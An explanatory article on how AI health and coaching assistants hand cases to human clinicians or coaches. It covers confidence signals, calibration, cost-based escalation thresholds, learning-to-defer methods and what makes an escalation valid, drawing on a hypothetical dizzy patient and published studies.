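# Escalation from AI systems to human clinicians and coaches: when it should happen, how it is tested, and what it costs

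## How an AI system passes a case to a human professional

AI systems now talk with patients and coaching clients. They take medical histories before appointments, phone people after operations, answer questions about medication and diet, and remind people to keep walking. Some of these conversations reach a point where a person should take over. *Escalation* is the decision, by an AI system or a rule around it, that a case needs a human professional. The *handoff* is the transfer that follows, from the alert until a professional accepts responsibility for the case. That professional may be a clinician (a licensed health worker such as a doctor, nurse or therapist) or a coach, who is trained in behaviour change but usually has no licence.

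### One case, link by link

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man uses an AI coaching app to help him exercise and lower his blood pressure. On a Tuesday evening, he types that he has felt dizzy on standing up ever since his doctor doubled the dose of one of his tablets on Saturday, and asks whether to skip his walk. The app drafts an answer and estimates how likely it is to be right. The estimate is below the threshold the service has set for answering, and this is the *trigger* that makes the app escalate instead. The app tells him that a nurse will call, and that he should ring the emergency number if he faints or gets chest pain.

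The AI system sends an *alert* to the nurse on duty, with the transcript and a short summary. Sending it doesn't ensure that she sees it, since she may be on another call or the alert may land in an inbox that nobody watches after six. *Receipt* occurs when she opens the alert and confirms that she has it. If the person who triggered the alert doesn't answer her call at 7:10 but answers when she tries again twenty minutes later, *contact* occurs on the second call. *Response time* runs from the alert to her first attempt, so it leaves out those twenty minutes, and a service has to record the time to contact separately. Some people never answer. The *reach rate* is the share of people who triggered an alert whom a professional then reached.

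The next step is *takeover*. She reads back through the conversation, asks whether he has fallen, has him measure his blood pressure sitting and then standing, and accepts the case as hers, which completes the handoff. The *decision* follows. She suspects the new dose is too high but has no authority to change it, so she phones the prescribing doctor, who lowers it. The last step is the *return to the AI*, in which she records the new dose and a week without hard exercise so that the app does not keep coaching him from Saturday's information.

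Healthcare in Europe describes a similar real service, an AI voice agent that phoned patients to collect blood pressure readings. The agent transferred the call to a licensed nurse or a medical assistant if a reading was outside the patient's range or the patient reported dizziness, blurred vision or chest pain. In urgent situations, it transferred the call immediately. Unlike the invented app, which escalated based on a number attached to its own answer, the voice agent used a list of danger signs. Most live studies use danger signs or a supervisor's judgement, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

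A danger-sign rule may well be better for the man with the new dose. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* argues that AI should not originate individual instructions that depend on things it cannot observe, such as examination findings or laboratory results, and that new or worsening treatment-related symptoms need a route back to someone accountable. On that view, his message should go to a professional even if the app's number had been high.

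Descriptions of real systems often cover only what triggers escalation. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a scoping review (a survey of the existing research on a subject), found many sources that refer to escalation to human support, but none that specified it in a testable form, with defined triggers, time limits, fallback behaviour and failure handling. In the Tuesday case, the fallback would be a rule for what happens if the nurse has not opened the alert after ten minutes. The review covers one field, in which delay can be dangerous, and other fields may do better, but these four elements are a fair list of what to look for in any service that promises human backup.

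### Four ways to place a human

The nurse in the example hears about the man only because the app raised an alert. Services can also involve a professional earlier, alongside the AI, or afterwards, and when they do so determines how much depends on the trigger.

**Approval before delivery.** Under this arrangement, the patient receives no advice until a professional has approved it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 60 scenarios with patient actors, using a version of Google's medical dialogue system AMIE that runs on the Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The system takes the history while a second software agent checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads and edits both, then either authorises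 the message or arranges a direct follow-up. Because every case reaches a physician, the software doesn't have to pick out the hard ones. However, the physician still relies on the draft, and one note printed in the paper omits that the next steps might require hospital care. The arrangement also takes a physician's time on every case and makes every patient wait.

In **live supervision**, a person watches the conversation as it happens and can interrupt. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. A physician followed each text chat over a video call with a shared screen and was to stop it if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused marked distress,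 if there was a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. This is somewhat reassuring about the conversations, but clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the study excluded mental health complaints, and zero stops in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100. With no interrupted chats, the study also can't show how a transfer would go. This form of supervision saves no physician time during the conversation, because a physician has to watch all of it.

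**Escalation by the AI on its own signal.** The invented case works this way, but clear real examples are scarce. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied Dora-NL1, an automated caller that phoned Dutch patients after cataract surgery in 2023 and 2024. Dora uses a classifier, an older kind of language software that sorts each reply into preset categories and attaches a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase, up to twice. If information on a symptom is still missing, the call defaults to "potential clinical concerns" and a recommendation for clinician review. Reported symptoms can lead to the same outcome, so not every escalation comes from the software's own uncertainty. The score measures only whether the software has understood the words. Two patients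 reported floaters (specks drifting across their vision), but Dora failed to capture the answer and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded no floaters. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a clinical model checks its own uncertainty, context and ethics and calls in a human itself. So far the design exists only on paper and has not been tested on patients.

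In **later review of transcripts**, staff read the conversation after it has taken place instead of following it live. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a Beijing trial in which heart patients put questions to ByteDance's Doubao Pro-32k model through WeChat. The system has no real-time alerts or automated escalation. Researchers read every log once a day and refer patients to the clinical team manually, so a message sent just after the daily reading could wait almost 24 hours. Staff tell patients not to rely on the AI for chest pain, fainting or thoughts of suicide, and to call for help themselves. The review does more to protect later patients, because a single critical error, such as a missing warning about chest pain, suspends the question-and-answer function until experts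 have corrected and retested it.

Authors use different labels for these arrangements. *Human-in-the-loop* here means that a person must act or approve at a set point before the case continues, as in approval before delivery. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way, and adds "human-on-the-loop" for systems that act first and have staff review selected cases afterwards. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, another scoping review, applies "human-in-the-loop" to the chatbot Therabot. Clinicians supervised Therabot's responses and stepped in when one was inappropriate. Most of the other studies in that review reported no human monitoring during use.

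A service can also move from one arrangement to another. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Healthesystems, a physician checks the renewals of the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, and those of the next 1,000 patients afterwards. (Becker's Hospital Review gives the first figure as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.) The system is designed to escalate uncertain cases to physicians throughout the pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the early physician review and the automatic escalation meaningful safeguards.

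The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which nobody had consulted, disagreed and recommended immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. Escalating cases when the system is uncertain does little to prevent this, because renewing an outdated prescription can look routine and so not trigger escalation.

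### Clinicians, coaches and the second escalation

In the invented case, the nurse had to phone a doctor. If the alert had gone to a human coach, there would have been one more step, because a coach cannot diagnose the dizziness or change the dose. The coach could recognize that the problem is outside coaching, tell the man so, and get him to a clinician quickly. Each extra step adds another alert that someone must open and another person who must reach him.

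Clinicians' limits differ by profession and country. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, propose one division of labour for primary care. An advanced practice nurse reviews AI-written messages and notes first, and handles low-risk triage (sorting patients by urgency) if the case fits a protocol agreed beforehand. The case goes to a physician if there is a red flag, a vulnerable patient or repeated contacts. Only an authorised prescriber may start or change a medicine. This is an opinion article and the proposal is not backed by a trial, but its boundaries are conventional. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* proposes a similar division for emergency departments, in which software may collect the patient's account but the licensed triage nurse makes the final decision on urgency.

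The line is harder to draw for coaches, and these proposals leave them out. Vedadi and colleagues treat individual diagnoses and treatment plans as the regulated work of licensed professionals, and they define "individualized medical advice" to include any *lifestyle change* tailored to a patient's needs and health goals. Taken literally, that covers most of a health coach's work. The definition is meant to restrain one research system, not to state the law, but it shows the difficulty. Advice to walk for half an hour is ordinary coaching for a healthy client but closer to a clinical decision for a man who gets dizzy on a new dose, and the coach may not know that his situation has changed. Competence matters as much as legal permission, because a coach who does not recognise the symptom will not pass the case on to a clinician.

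### How to count the mistakes

To test whether a system escalates the right cases, someone, usually a group of experts, has to judge independently which cases needed a professional. Their judgement is the *reference standard*. A system makes a *missed escalation* when it keeps a case that needed a professional by this standard, and an *unnecessary escalation* when it passes on a case that didn't.

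*Sensitivity* is the share of cases needing escalation that the system escalated, and *specificity* is the share of the other cases that it did not escalate. *Positive predictive value* is the share of escalated cases that needed escalation. When few cases need escalation, this value can be very low even if the system misses none of them.

Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can differ widely for the same system, as they did for Dora. Wanten and colleagues compared Dora's calls with clinicians' own telephone consultations for 87 patients one week after surgery. The clinicians found one patient with a concern, and Dora flagged that patient and 50 others. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, though based on only one case, while its specificity was 42% and its positive predictive value was 2%.

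The figures also depend on the reference standard. When a clinician listened to recordings of Dora's week-one calls instead, specificity was 79%. At four weeks, hospital visits identified four patients who needed a change of care although Dora had raised no concern. Three of them had no symptoms, and only an eye examination could have found the problem. Human judges also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and hospital staff extracted quality measures from records, and nearly half of the disagreements were due to human error. These percentages are therefore not enough to define a valid escalation.

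### The argument for human backup

The case for letting an AI system talk to patients or clients on its own, with professionals in reserve, rests on four premises:

1. The system recognises the cases it would handle badly.
2. A suitable person receives the case and reaches the patient in time.
3. That person handles such cases better than the AI would.
4. The service can sustain all this at the volume of cases it really gets.

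Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

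## What low confidence means and when it should trigger an escalation

The argument for human backup depends on the AI system identifying the cases it would handle badly. Developers usually try to do this with a *confidence signal*, any number or label they take as a sign of how likely the AI's answer is to be right. However, people use "low confidence" for at least four different situations, and a threshold on the signal works properly for only one of them.

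### Four situations that get the same name

In the invented case of the man who felt dizzy on his new dose, the app may have every fact a clinician would want and still be likely to answer wrongly because the question is hard. Escalation helps if the nurse would be more likely to get it right.

The app may instead lack information. Nobody can say whether he should walk until they know how his blood pressure changes when he stands up, and a nurse would start by finding out. The app can ask him to measure it, which is cheaper than having a nurse ask.

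He might also ask the app to choose a lower dose. That request is out of scope for a coaching app, even if the model would pick the right dose 99 times out of 100.

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose another client writes that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs and eases when he rests, and the app replies, with 97% confidence, that he has strained a muscle. Tightness that comes with effort and goes with rest is a textbook sign of narrowed heart arteries, so the reply may well be wrong, but the threshold would let it through. Suppose a different client asks whether to eat a banana before or after her walk, and the model's confidence is 40%. The threshold would alert a nurse unnecessarily, since either answer is fine.

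A confidence signal only estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The service needs a separate rule for which requests are in scope, and it has to account for the stakes when setting the confidence threshold for escalation. Roy's design separates some of these checks by assessing uncertainty and context in different layers.

Missing information is the murkiest of the four, because it may or may not lower the signal. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether current models treat a gap in the facts differently from a case for a clinician. They took 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence on each, which gave 200 snapshots. At every snapshot, the model had to give a diagnosis, request one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200. With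 all the evidence in front of it, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen requested another fact half the time, although none was left. (The prompt didn't tell the models that the record was complete.)

Yang and Wu also compared the facts that Qwen requested with facts drawn at random from the same patient's record. Qwen went on to diagnose in 68% of cases after a requested fact and 57% after a random one. The difference in correct diagnoses was smaller, at 44% of cases against 38%, and chance could explain either difference. Nobody has established which action was right at each snapshot, so the study can't be used to rank the three models. But it suggests that which cases reach a clinician depends heavily on which model a service buys.

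In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the new option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. These low rates don't necessarily show poor judgment, because each question still contains all its clinical details, and a model that has worked out the deleted answer may reasonably pick the nearest one left. GPT-5's average stated confidence also fell, from 81% on the intact questions to 69% on the altered ones. A more worrying result is that warnings in the prompt about incomplete or ambiguous details barely changed any model's confidence.

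How a service offers the choice seems to matter. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained more safely when given an explicit option to abstain, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

### How a system computes its confidence

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and use the largest as the model's confidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, did this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-oriented Jais-adapted-7B-chat. However, Jais often answered with an Arabic letter, so counting only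 Latin letters changed its apparent answer on 35% of the Arabic questions.

Patients don't supply four options, and the method is less reliable with free text. One common approach is to average the token probabilities over the whole answer, but this can hide doubt about the diagnosis. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a study of confidence in medical consultations, describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a phrase it produced as five tokens. The model gave a low probability to the first token, "Ant". After that, the rest of the phrase was almost forced, so the later tokens got very high probabilities and brought the average up to 0.754.

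*Stated confidence* is simpler, because the developer asks the model for a number. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question, then used a second prompt to ask how certain it was of that answer, from 0 to 100. This works on any model, including those whose makers don't release token probabilities (Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5). But the model generates the number as text, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities. With the correct option deleted, Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 66%.

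A developer can also ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of the ten name the same diagnosis, the confidence is 80%. But a model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer all ten times and score 100%. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a related design that compares prescriptions across successive versions of a learned prompt and defers when they vary widely.

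Counting agreement requires a decision about when two answers are the same, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words. *Semantic entropy* handles this by grouping answers by meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), a study outside medicine, sets out one version of the computation:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Convert each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning.
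3. Put answers into one cluster if their vectors are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.75).
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster to get the cluster's probability P.
5. Compute the entropy, −Σ P ln P, over all the clusters.

The entropy is 0.33 if one cluster holds 90% of the probability and another holds 10%, and 1.09 if three clusters hold 40%, 30% and 30%. Higher entropy means the model's answers are more scattered across different meanings, and the service escalates when the entropy exceeds a chosen value. Like plain agreement, entropy can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

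*Conformal prediction* produces a set of candidate answers instead of a single score. In the version Mariya used, the developer takes questions with known answers and gives each a score equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for any new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the correct option at least 90% of the time.

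A service could answer when the set holds one option and escalate when it holds several. In Mariya's results, the guarantee held almost exactly in all 24 settings, but at the 90% target Qwen's sets in English contained on average 2.5 of the four options. Fewer than a third held a single option, so the service would escalate more than two thirds of the questions to a human. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it can hold overall and still fail on questions about heart disease.

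Finally, a developer can train a separate classifier. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, averaged a language model's internal activations over its output and trained a small neural network on them to estimate the probability that a disorder was present. The further this estimate is from 50%, the more confident the system. But a classifier's score has to relate to the right question, and Dora's doesn't, because it measures how well the system understood the patient's words.

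### Calibration and the risk-coverage curve

To use any of these signals in a threshold, a service needs to know how the number relates to actual mistakes. *Calibration* is the agreement between the two: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

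ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so underconfidence counts the same as overconfidence.

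Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Mariya's two models started with calibration errors between 0.242 and 0.486, all from overconfidence. She divided the models' raw option scores by a single number, the *temperature*, which she fitted on half the questions and tested on the other half. This removed 82% to 93% of the error.

But a model can be well calibrated and still useless for escalation. A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence on every one has zero calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to decide which cases to pass on. Jais came close to this. After the repair, nearly all its confidences on Arabic questions were near the level of a random guess. Given a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, the signal ranked the correct one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. For Qwen on English questions, the figure was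 73%. Changing the temperature can't improve this ranking, which is based on the gap between the top two options, because it rescales every gap by the same factor.

The *risk-coverage curve* shows how well confidence ranks the cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the AI answers itself, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to rank all cases by confidence, keep the top fraction, compute the error rate among them, and repeat for every fraction from one case to all. If the confidence signal is useful, risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks. Qwen's error rate was 43.9% when it answered every English question, and 9.8% when it answered only the fifth it was most confident about and left the other four fifths to someone else.

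Raising the threshold doesn't always help, though. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that accuracy among the answered cases is guaranteed not to fall as the threshold rises only when the system does no better in any range of scores than it does above that range. He finds that this condition tends to hold when uncertainty comes from sparse data, including in a clinical triage dataset, but can fail when circumstances change over time. In a test on film ratings split by date, using the number of past observations as the confidence signal produced as many drops in accuracy as abstaining at random.

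The mechanism seen with film ratings also applies to blood pressure. If an app had six months of records on the man in the example, a signal based on the amount of data would be high. But if he hadn't mentioned Saturday's new dose, those records would not reflect the change in his treatment.

### How often errors come with high confidence

A wrong answer given with high confidence gets past any threshold, so the share of errors made with high confidence is a good test of escalating on low confidence. Three studies allow a direct count. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used the 500 intact MedMCQA questions. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* covers 237 exam questions, with confidence rated on a scale up to 10. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* covers radiology answers written for patients, and the count there includes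 only the errors with the worst score.

| Source | What counts as high confidence | Share of errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | above 80% | GPT-5 20%, GPT-4o 83%, GPT-4o-mini 84%, LLaMA-3-8B 89%, Mistral-7B 99% |
| *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* | 8 or more | Sider Fusion 88%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 94%, GPT-4o 94%, DeepSeek V3 94% |
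| *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* | the study's own "high" label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%, GPT-4o mini 94%, Grok 100% |

Each percentage in the first row is the model's rate of confident errors divided by its rate of all errors. GPT-5, for example, was wrong on 17.2% of the questions and confidently wrong on 3.4%.

On the nursing exam, GPT-4o gave 232 of its 237 answers a confidence of 8 or more. A rule that escalated every answer below 8 would have escalated only five, four of them wrong. Its positive predictive value would be 80%, so someone who looked only at the escalated answers would think the rule worked very well. But GPT-4o made 71 mistakes, and the rule would have caught only four of them, a sensitivity of under 6%.

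GPT-5 does much better on the MedMCQA test, where an 80% confidence cut-off would have caught about four fifths of its mistakes. Some of this may be due to how it uses the confidence scale. Its average confidence was 81%, just above the cut-off, so the same rule may well have escalated many correct answers too. The paper doesn't report how many.

Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average calibration error (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063). GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 were all between 0.09 and 0.10, and GPT-4o was worst at 0.127. Higher accuracy didn't always mean better calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy (90.4%) but the second-worst calibration. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found the same ranking for the two models that appear in both studies, with errors of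 0.040 for GPT-5 and 0.119 for GPT-4o.

Newer models seem to be better calibrated, so the poor figures for GPT-4o shouldn't stand for the whole field. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which isn't a medical test, includes more recent models and on the whole supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.169, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and also recent, had an error of 0.344, worse than any of the others listed here. A service that picks a light model to save money can't assume it is as well calibrated as a larger model from the same family.

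The effect of model size itself on calibration is less clear. Boie and colleagues saw calibration improve with size within the GPT-5 family. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that open models answering questions about medical images were all overconfident, and that the larger ones were no better calibrated. Training methods and the type of task probably matter as much as size.

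The choice of confidence signal also matters, though only slightly for the better models. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 US exam questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Token probabilities scored better for every model, but for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 against 0.10 for stated confidence.

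Nearly all of this evidence comes from exam questions with a fixed list of options. The radiology study is closest to what patients see, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy in it never exceeded 0.124. It tested older models, so these studies don't show how well a current model's confidence predicts its accuracy in a real conversation with a patient.

### Where to put the threshold

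Suppose for now that the signal is perfectly calibrated. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, C the cost of an error, and R the cost of having a professional review the case. If the AI answers, the expected cost is p × C. If it escalates to a human who never errs, the cost is R. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

p × C > R, that is, when p > R ÷ C.

If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the system should escalate whenever the probability of error is above 1/20, or 5%. It should answer only when its confidence is above 95%.

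Real clinicians make mistakes. If the human errs on a share h of the cases, escalation costs R + h × C, and the rule becomes

p > h + R ÷ C.

If h is 3%, the threshold rises from 5% to 8% because escalation prevents fewer errors. A case with a 6% chance of an AI error has an expected cost of 1.2 if the AI answers and 1.6 if it goes to a human (1 for the review and 0.6 for the human's expected errors). The relevant h is the human error rate on escalated cases, which may be harder than average. If clinicians get 15% of those cases wrong, the threshold is 20%.

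R includes the patient's wait as well as the clinician's time, so it grows when the queue does, and the threshold can rise with it. C depends on the question. For the banana question, an error might cost 2 on this scale, and with h at 3%, the system should answer unless its chance of being wrong is above 53%. For the chest pain question, an error might cost 1,000. R ÷ C is then only 0.1%, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the AI or the human is more likely to be wrong.

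This formula can justify the danger-sign rules that most live services use. A clinician can examine the man with the tight chest and record his heart's electrical activity, and the app can't, so h is probably lower than p for every such patient. The app should therefore escalate all of them, and it doesn't need to estimate p for each one.

Low thresholds are hard to apply in practice. With a threshold of 5%, the confidence signal must separate a 4% chance of error from a 6% chance. The best-calibrated model in the study by Boie and colleagues had an average gap of 6 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on exam questions, which is larger than the threshold itself. To use a threshold this low, a service would need much better calibration on its own cases. Otherwise, it should fall back on rules.

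### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule for escalating to a perfect human dates to 1970, when Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections for classifiers that may decline to decide. Doku traces the later literature on abstention back to this work. Chow's *reject option* depends only on the machine's probability of error, and every rejection carries the same penalty, whatever happens afterward.

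*Learning to defer* also takes the human's performance into account. Madras and colleagues (2018) framed deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of the AI and the expert, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train the predictor and the deferral rule together. In the notation above, p and h both become functions of the individual case. The system learns where the AI and the human each tend to fail, and escalates only when the human's advantage is worth the cost. A case that is hard for the AI may not be worth escalating if it is just as hard for the clinician, which a plain confidence threshold would miss.

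*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of choosing an expert as a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed charge for the consultation, which has the same form as the rule here. The paper also addresses the approach's main drawback, that training normally needs every expert's answer on every training case. Its method matched the accuracy of the standard one with fewer than 40% of those answers. The experiments used general machine-learning datasets. In a clinic, each answer would be a professional's opinion on a past case, so the saving could matter a lot.

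The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow, which Google DeepMind and Google Research presented in July 2023. It is an add-on for software that reads medical images and predates the current use of language models with patients. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs only three things about each past case:

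- the image software's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is)
- the clinician's reading of the same image
- the truth, for example from a biopsy

CoDoC learns from such cases, typically a few hundred, at which scores the software has been more accurate than the clinicians and at which it has been less accurate. For a new case, it accepts the software's reading if the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician if the score is in between. It does not use the image or change the original software.

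On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows and missed no true positives. In a simulation where the AI handled some cases alone, CoDoC reduced the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. These are the developer's own results on historical data, and CoDoC did not defer any cases to clinicians in live care. Unlike a coaching app, CoDoC also had the advantage of a task with a single yes-or-no answer that biopsies or follow-up could check.

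### Guided deferral

CoDoC passes on only the case. Strong and colleagues argue that a clinician who receives a hard case should also get the AI's reasoning, as they would from a colleague. They call this *guided deferral* and built a system that does it. Their 13-billion-parameter language model reads written reports of lumbar spine MRI scans and judges whether the spinal canal or the nerve openings are too narrow at each of six levels. It gives a probability that the disorder is present, the top reason to think it is, and the top reason to think it isn't.

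The project is a useful comparison of signals on one task. The model's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.27, while the separate classifier on its internal activations had an error of 0.01. The second figure overstates how well calibrated the classifier is, because about 95% of the labels in the dataset are negative and easy negatives dominate the average. Strong and colleagues therefore propose a variant of the measure that gives sparse bins more weight. On that variant the errors are 0.23 and 0.08, so the classifier is still clearly better calibrated.

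In the pilot, 20 researchers with a biomedical background but no specialism in spinal disorders judged the 30 most uncertain of the 540 test cases, roughly 5%. Each participant first judged a case alone. If their answer matched the model's, they moved on. If not, they saw the model's reasoning and could keep or change their answer. All 20 were more accurate with this guidance than without it, and with it they were on average more accurate than the model alone.

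The participants also changed their minds at different rates depending on whether the model was right, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting its answers. But the design couldn't correct errors that a participant and the model shared, because those cases got no second look. Non-specialists who read reports at their own pace also have more to gain from a hint than a spinal surgeon would. How well clinicians decide on uncertain cases is a separate question, which this pilot only begins to address.

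### Can one cut-off be safe for every task?

Suppose a vendor sells one system for coaching, medication questions and symptom checks, and has it escalate whenever confidence is below 70%. There's a reasonable case for this rule, because staff can understand a single number, auditors can check it, and 70% means the same thing in every conversation if the confidence signal is well calibrated.

Even with perfect calibration, the right cut-off would depend on how much an error costs relative to a review. With a 70% cut-off, the system answers when its chance of being wrong is as high as 30%. If the human reviewer is always right, that cut-off is optimal only when an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review, which could be true for questions about snacks. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, answering at 71% confidence has an expected cost of 5.8, compared with 1 for a review.

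A confidence of 70% also has no fixed meaning in practice. Before the temperature correction, Mariya's Qwen model had more than 99% confidence in its answers to 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. The vendor's 70% cut-off would let all of them through. After the correction, the model's confidence on the same questions ranged from about 27% to 83%, so the cut-off would stop many answers that it would have let through before.

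A single model's calibration also varies by subject. Boie and colleagues found an average calibration error across six models of 0.041 on questions about skin and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Social and preventive medicine is probably the closest of the 20 subjects to health coaching, though its exam questions also cover a good deal of public health. They conclude that no single threshold is best everywhere, because a stricter one withholds more correct answers along with the wrong ones.

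For a system that handles everything from snacks to chest pain, the threshold has to vary with how serious an error would be, and the service has to check it separately on each kind of case. A vendor could make a single cut-off safe by setting it for the most dangerous task, say at 97%, but nurses would then receive many escalations about trivial matters such as snacks. A single cut-off is sensible within one narrow task, where errors are about equally serious and the developer has checked the signal against known outcomes.

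## What counts as a valid escalation

An alert that an app sends because of low confidence may still be pointless, come too late, or go to somebody who can do nothing about it. An escalation is valid if it meets five conditions:

1. On the information available at the time, the case needed a professional.
2. The alert came early enough for a professional to make a difference.
3. It went to someone competent to act on it.
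4. It carried enough information for that person to start work.
5. That person accepted responsibility for the case.

Need concerns the decision to escalate, while timing, competence, information and acceptance concern the handoff. Tests can easily cover the decision and leave out the handoff. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing health AI systems, graders assess "appropriate escalation" by checking whether the system identifies when to escalate, recognises red flags and urgent symptoms, and spots situations that call for professional judgement. A system could do all of this perfectly even if nobody read its alerts.

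### Need, judged without hindsight

Suppose the nurse has the dizzy man measure his blood pressure sitting and then standing, and it barely changes. He had skipped dinner, and he feels fine once he has eaten. The escalation turned out to be unneeded, but it was still valid, because the app had only the information that the dizziness had followed a new dose, and a careful nurse would have wanted to check that. If the app had instead recommended that he drink some water and carry on, it would have missed an escalation even if he came to no harm.

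An escalation's outcome is a poor measure of whether it was needed, but services are tempted to score by it because outcomes are in the records. In *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care*, two lung specialists independently reviewed the patient's chart for every alert set off by an abnormal reading or a reported symptom. They counted an escalation as having influenced care if it led to a faster assessment, an unplanned test or a treatment. This is a good measure of what alerts lead to, but it would count a pointless scan that someone ordered because of an alert and leave out a phone call in which a nurse asked the right questions and correctly found nothing wrong.

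### Early enough to put things right

An alert has to come early enough to leave time for the rest of the handoff. If a nurse usually opens alerts within 10 minutes, needs another 30 to get people on the phone, and needs 10 more to work out what is going on, the handoff can take 50 minutes. An alert that leaves 45 is too late even when everyone does their job.

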